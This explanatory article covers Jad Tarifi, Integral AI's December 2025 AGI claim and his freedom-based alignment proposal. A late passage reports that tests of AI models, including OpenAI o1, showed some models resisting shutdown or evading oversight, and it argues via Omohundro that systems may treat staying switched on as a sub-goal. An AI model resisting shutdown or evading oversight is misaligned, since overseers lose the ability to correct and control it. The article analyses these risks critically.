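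Other researchers have argued for judging intelligence by how efficiently a system learns. François Chollet did so in 2019, when he was at Google, and built a set of visual puzzles to test it. Tarifi's energy condition is much more unusual.

Romero objected that safety and efficiency were things to expect of any AI, and that general intelligence ought to involve some intention of its own. Tarifi replied that he was trying to reproduce only the neocortex, which he thinks has no drives and works to avoid surprise. A user can supply a goal as broad as discovering the truth about the universe, and the system will break it into smaller goals until it looks autonomous from outside. (He has a particular goal in mind for such systems, which is to increase freedom.)

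The definition sets no minimum for how difficult or varied the skills must be, so a robot that safely learned to sort a few new kinds of screw might qualify. A system that did most office work better than people could still fail if it used too much electricity.

### The December 2025 announcement

Integral AI (2025) announced on December 8 that it had successfully tested "the world's first AGI-capable model". The term is ambiguous, but Tarifi called the model "still in its infancy" and said the company now had to scale it up, so the claim is that the model can become AGI. The company set out three criteria, similar to those he had given Romero.

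| Criterion | Requirement | Evidence in the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Learning unaided | New skills in new fields, with no existing dataset or human help | Robots "observed acquiring new skills", without saying which |
| Safety | No catastrophic risks or unintended side effects | No record of errors or accidents |
| Energy | No more in total than a human learning the same skill | No measurements |

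The ban on datasets and human help is stricter than anything in the interview. It would exclude the company's own work for Denso, in which robots learn from demonstrations.

The energy criterion is very demanding. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so it uses about 2 kilowatt-hours over 100 hours of practising a skill. An Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI, draws up to 700 watts and at full power would use that much in under three hours. A robot's motors would need power too.

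Integral AI's phrase "total energy cost of system learning" doesn't make clear which energy to count, and the choice could change the result more than a thousandfold. Counting the whole body, which uses about 100 watts at rest, would raise the human's allowance to 10 kilowatt-hours. The learner also brings years of experience to the task, and running a brain for 20 years takes about 3,500 kilowatt-hours. If the model's earlier training counts, the human's upbringing presumably should too.

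Robohorizon's *Integral AI Claims AGI Breakthrough With 'World Model'* (2025) reports that the model met all three criteria in a closed test environment, and that the evidence consisted mainly of the Honda R&D project and Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes crates around a warehouse. The player can't pull crates, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve. Tarifi claims that the model started with no knowledge of the game and reached a professional standard by playing.

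Sokoban is a fair test of planning, but machine-learning programs had done well at it long before Integral AI's model. In 2017 DeepMind researchers tested an agent that used a learned model to imagine future moves, and it solved 85% of their levels. Two years later another DeepMind agent, trained by trial and error, solved nearly all of them. Integral AI's model might have learned from far fewer games, which would be impressive, but the reports don't include the number. The game also doesn't test the safety criterion, because a player who ruins a level can start again, while a robot learning to cook has to avoid a fire on its first try. A program that begins without knowing Sokoban's rules probably has to ruin many levels before it learns that boxes get stuck in corners.

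### Supporters and sceptics

Danaylov was the announcement's most enthusiastic supporter. He called it "a credible claim that AGI may have just arrived", or at least its foundation, and praised the design as a serious break from making language models ever larger. He based this on his conversation with Tarifi and reported no test of his own. Three months later he sounded more cautious, telling Bloomberg that the company's claims were "extremely bold" and that those who can't afford to recreate the existing approach have to invent a new one. That explains why a small company would try something different, but it isn't evidence that the attempt succeeded.

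Robohorizon liked the idea of measurable criteria but objected that the company had set its own criteria and then declared that it had met them. A forum post, *Tokyo Startup Claims It Built A Brain Inspired AGI That Teaches Itself*, described outside experts as "extremely skeptical" and said there was no public proof yet. In or after March 2026, Entrepreneur Loop still described the claims as unverified by outsiders.

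The sceptics have the better case, even though parts of the design are reasonable. Integral AI could have let outsiders test the model on an unfamiliar task and measure its power use without revealing how it works. The company's own criteria are well suited to such a test.

OpenAI made a similar claim in September 2026, when it released GPT-6 Astra. Its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI and told reporters, "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition, and OpenAI was opening the model to paying customers within days.

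The two companies also define AGI differently. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and sets no limit on energy. Axios reports that Astra's training used more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. At 700 watts each, those chips would use as much energy in about a tenth of a second as Tarifi's human learner uses in total, 2 kilowatt-hours. Astra could therefore meet OpenAI's definition and fall far short of Tarifi's, if its training counts under his definition.

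### His role in late 2026

Tarifi still appears to be running Integral AI while he starts another company, Superintelligence Foundry. The heading of a 2026 speaker's page from IRCN, the University of Tokyo institute, lists him as chief executive and co-founder of Superintelligence Foundry. But the biography on that page says he is "currently the CEO and co-founder of Integral AI" and is "currently launching" the Foundry. Danaylov's page, last modified in July 2026, also calls him chief executive of Integral AI, though that edit may not have changed his biography.

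It is unclear what the Foundry does. IRCN calls it "the next chapter in his entrepreneurial journey" but doesn't name the other founder or founders, or explain how the venture relates to Integral AI. The name may refer to his plan for networks of automated factories that build robots, which was part of the Genesis announcement. The Foundry could equally be a new organization for the AGI work, or an investment business. "Next chapter" suggests he may eventually leave Integral AI, but there is no sign that he has resigned or that the company has closed.

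## What does he say about alignment and the future with AGI?

Tarifi expects an AGI to have no aims of its own, so he treats alignment mainly as the question of which aim people should give it. His answer is freedom, meaning the power to know, choose and act, not an absence of constraints. He would support it with an "alignment economy", in which the price of an action depends on how much it increases or reduces freedom. He set most of this out in his January 2025 interview with Romero, who liked the vision but kept finding problems with it.

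### An intelligence without drives

In Tarifi's account of the brain, drives such as hunger come from the body and from the limbic system, a group of regions beneath the neocortex. Evolution has given both expectations. The body, for example, expects regular food, so hunger is a surprise. The neocortex doesn't know why the body wants food, but it learns to shop and cook because that prevents the surprise.

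Tarifi told Romero that because he is imitating only the neocortex, engineers could add drives later, or the system could adopt its user's drives and work as an extension of that person. He said ChatGPT already behaves a little like this, since a user can ask it to act as a doctor and it isn't tied to that role.

Romero wondered whether robots might be an exception, because they can break and so might develop something like pain. Tarifi replied that a thing can break without feeling anything, and Romero conceded that he was projecting. Tarifi added that a robot could imitate resentment about washing the dishes, but that nobody has to build it to do so.

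Friston's theory faces a well-known puzzle. If a brain only works to avoid surprise, why doesn't it find a dark, quiet room and stay there? The usual answer is that a body in a dark room soon gets hungry. Tarifi's AGI has no body to feed, so without instructions it might well stay in the room. That is close to what he predicts, but it means the AGI's behavior depends entirely on the instructions. One of his own examples of a goal a user might set was to "become as powerful as possible".

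### Freedom as the shared aim

Tarifi thinks that aligning AI requires people to solve the "even harder problem" of aligning themselves. He told Romero that this was a difficult subject because movements of the early 20th century began with ideals such as equality and ended in tragedy. He wants a goal that people can share despite their differences.

He starts with the idea that any agent perceives, decides and acts, and must also maintain itself because it has a body. Taken to infinity, these four activities become knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality, which together make up freedom. Tarifi says each part reinforces the others but doesn't explain how. A village doctor can illustrate the links. Knowing more about disease leads to better decisions about treatment, good decisions bring the trust and money to treat more people, and good health lets the doctor keep learning.

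But knowledge, power and vitality seem able to reinforce one another without benevolence. A drug cartel, for example, can learn, grow stronger and keep itself going. Tarifi describes benevolence as the capacity to make good decisions, but "good" can mean effective or kind, and a competent thief makes effective decisions. He needs an argument for why the capacity to make effective decisions would also produce kind ones.

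### Does long-term planning lead to benevolence?

His argument begins with evolution, which he restates as a tendency for freer systems to survive. Romero objected that mass extinctions have tended to kill complex animals such as dinosaurs and spare the phytoplankton, the microscopic algae that drift in the sea. (Phytoplankton is a poor example. The extinction that ended the dinosaurs also destroyed about nine in ten species of one major group, the algae with chalky plates. But large land animals did fare badly.)

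Tarifi accepted the objection and said that one has to define freedom over several timescales. This saves the claim but may make it circular. Dinosaurs flourished for more than 150 million years, so if they count as unfree because an asteroid finally killed them, "freer systems survive" is true by definition. Romero had made the same complaint about "survival of the fittest", and Tarifi had agreed with him. To avoid the circularity, Tarifi would need a way to measure a species' freedom before anyone knows whether it survives.

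He also bases his case for benevolence on these timescales. Gaining freedom by wrecking everything around you is "shooting yourself in the foot", he told Romero, because an agent that does this has planned only for the short term. He argues that an agent that plans over every timescale has to look after the whole ecosystem.

Game theory has a precise version of this idea. Suppose two agents meet again and again. In each round both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they cheat each other, while an agent that cheats a cooperating partner gets 5. If the victim never cooperates again, the cheat gets 5 once and 1 in every later round. Let δ be the weight an agent gives to each round relative to the one before. Cooperating for ever is then at least as good as cheating when

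3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ),

which works out to δ ≥ 1/2. An agent that cares enough about the future will cooperate out of self-interest, much as Tarifi says.

But this depends on the victim's ability to retaliate. If the victim has to keep cooperating, the cheat gets 5 in every round, and cheating remains the better choice however patient the cheat is. An AGI with close to infinite power could be in the cheat's position. Humans have wiped out many species they didn't depend on and kept prospering.

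Tarifi partly avoids this problem because he wants people to give an AGI the aim of increasing freedom "not for itself, but for the entire ecosystem around it", rather than relying on it to reason its way to benevolence. He then only has to persuade humans of the argument about timescales, and humans do depend on one another. When Romero doubted that humans live up to such a standard, Tarifi said that they at least try.

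Tarifi's proposal leaves open the problem most alignment researchers work on, which is how to make a system pursue the aim its makers intended and not something that merely resembles it. According to Danaylov, Tarifi's AGI would simulate possible futures and choose the actions that most increase people's ability to know, choose, act and renew themselves. Someone would still have to turn those abilities into a score that a program can calculate.

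### The alignment economy

Tarifi imagines that everyone will have AI agents working for them, and that all these agents will share freedom as their highest aim. When a user wants something that conflicts with freedom, such as an unhealthy habit, the agents would rely on prices. Actions that reduce freedom would be expensive, and people would earn money for actions that advance it.

As an illustration, suppose that one unit of freedom is worth $10. (The figure is invented.) Then

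price = −$10 × change in freedom.

An action that adds 3 units has a price of −$30, so the person who takes it earns $30. An action that removes 5 units costs $50. Someone who does both pays a net $20.

The economist Arthur Pigou argued for the same principle in 1920, when he proposed taxing activities that harm bystanders and subsidising those that help them. Carbon taxes also follow this logic, and officials can estimate how many tonnes of carbon dioxide a company emits from the fuel it burns. But Tarifi gave Romero no unit for measuring freedom and no way to weigh its four parts against each other. Suppose a factory adds 4 units of power but reduces its neighbours' vitality by 1 unit through dirty air. With equal weights, the total is +3 and the owner earns $30, but if vitality counts five times as much as power, the total is −1 and the owner pays $10.

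Tarifi also did not say who would do the measuring. Romero thought an AI could work out such prices, and Danaylov's account of an AGI comparing simulated futures suggests that Tarifi agrees. If so, the system people are trying to align would also judge what counts as aligned, and people would need an independent way to check its judgments. Tarifi did not describe a court or an appeal process for a factory owner who disputes the bill.

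The scheme also has a funding gap. If everyone behaved well, it would collect nothing and still owe $10 for every unit of freedom gained, so it would cost more the better it worked. A community that raised its freedom by 1,000 units would have to find $10,000 from fees, taxes or newly created money.

Romero objected that people wouldn't go along with such prices, given the history of government and hierarchy. Tarifi agreed that this was the hard part. He proposed starting with a single group that sets prices among its members and lets anyone join. He expects the group to become more attractive as it grows and eventually to outperform competing systems.

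If joining is voluntary, however, people whose actions would earn money have a reason to join, while a polluter who would owe $50 has a reason to stay out, which may widen the gap in the accounts. A large group might deal with this by charging outsiders who want to trade with it, but a small group couldn't.

When Romero asked for a step-by-step plan and said he was sceptical of utopias, Tarifi replied "me too" and declined to give a plan because, he said, the future is open-ended. For now he is spreading the idea through his book, a website and talks. He hopes to set up local systems later and then persuade governments. He also thinks nobody can impose freedom on people, because they have to choose it.

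### Misuse and unplanned drives

Romero asked how an AI would tell a request for a cancer cure from a request for a new bioweapon. Tarifi replied that the AGI would support its user while keeping the world's freedom in mind as its highest intention. That could help if the developers had built in the intention and the system could detect lies about the purpose of the work, but it wouldn't stop someone who trained a system without that intention.

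Prices don't solve this either, because someone may be willing to pay. Economists often prefer a strict limit to a tax when going slightly too far could be disastrous, as with bioweapons. Tarifi could set a price so high that it amounted to a ban, but he didn't mention this option.

After the recording ended, the two men talked about what an AGI might want. They agreed that people tend to project their own motives onto it. Tarifi said this habit was endemic in AI research, where people borrow motives from humans, animals and game theory with no reason to think they apply. He thinks an AGI won't develop drives unless someone puts them in, because it has no evolutionary need for them.

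Romero called this the most logically consistent view but doubted it was right. Intelligence emerged in humans without a designer, and he thought motives might emerge with it in machines, perhaps because people write the training data and set the tasks. Tests of AI models, including the OpenAI o1 results Romero cited, have since shown repeatedly that some will resist shutdown or evade oversight.

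A model may resist shutdown only because it can't finish its task once it is off, so such behaviour doesn't prove that it has a survival instinct. But this explanation is also a problem for Tarifi, because he says that a system with a broad enough goal will create its own sub-goals. Staying switched on is a useful sub-goal for almost any purpose, as the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008. If Omohundro is right, a system can act as if it had a drive for self-preservation even if nobody built one in. Even an AGI that sought freedom only for others would have a reason to protect itself, because it couldn't help them once it was off.

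### The Freedom Series and life after AGI

Tarifi sets out these ideas most fully in his 2024 book *The Rise of Superintelligence*, whose subtitle calls it a guidebook for human emancipation. Freedom Series Tour's *Envisioning a Positive Future with AGI*, a page for a talk he gave in Tokyo in January 2025, describes the book as the first of four volumes in his Freedom Series, and the series as combining a technical route to AGI with a worldview and practical advice.

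A user called "Integral" last edited Open Library's catalogue entry for *The Rise of Superintelligence* (2024), so the description there probably comes from Tarifi's company. The description rejects both "dystopian fears of robot overlords" and "utopian dreams of effortless abundance". People would serve as a "compass" for AGI by supplying context and meaning. In Tarifi's brain analogy, they would play the role of the limbic system.

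Tarifi expects machines to produce a great deal. Danaylov describes Tarifi's plan for a "Supernet", a worldwide network of AGI agents that would run factories, laboratories and homes. The notes to his August 2025 appearance on AI & The Future of Work mention "recursive superfactories", presumably factories that build more factories. In that episode, Tarifi discussed what happens once AGI does most of the labour, and why the "price of action" then becomes critical.

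Tarifi seems to expect prices to survive but to depend on how an action affects other people's freedom. This doesn't sound like post-scarcity in the usual sense, where goods are so plentiful that prices hardly matter. Payments for helpful actions might replace some lost wages, though that would make it more urgent to know who funds them. Dan Turchin, the podcast's host, rejects AGI as a goal. In his newsletter for AI & The Future of Work, he argues for judging AI by whether it helps with problems such as famine, war and pandemics, which are at least easier to measure than freedom.

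Tarifi's advice to young people follows from the same outlook. He told Fore (2026) that higher education "as we know it" is close to obsolete. The article, *Ex–Google exec says degrees in law and medicine are a waste*, is an updated version of a story from August 2025. He thinks agency, emotional awareness and strong human bonds will matter more than credentials, and he encourages young people to learn to connect deeply with others and with themselves. He may be right about the long run, but hospitals still require surgeons to have a medical degree.

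He doesn't think a good outcome is assured. He told Acronym that if people make poor choices, "the universe would recycle us". He said people need a positive vision so they know what to fight for.

His views on alignment changed little between the end of 2024 and the end of 2025. In December 2024 he was already linking alignment to collective human wisdom and calling AGI a new beginning for humanity (Socrates, 2024, *Dr. Jad Tarifi of Integral AI*). (Socrates is a pen name of Danaylov's.) A year later, in Integral AI's announcement, he spoke of expanding "freedom and collective agency". His claims about the technology strengthened much more. In the first interview he thought all the ingredients for AGI were available, and by the second he said his company had a model that could become AGI.
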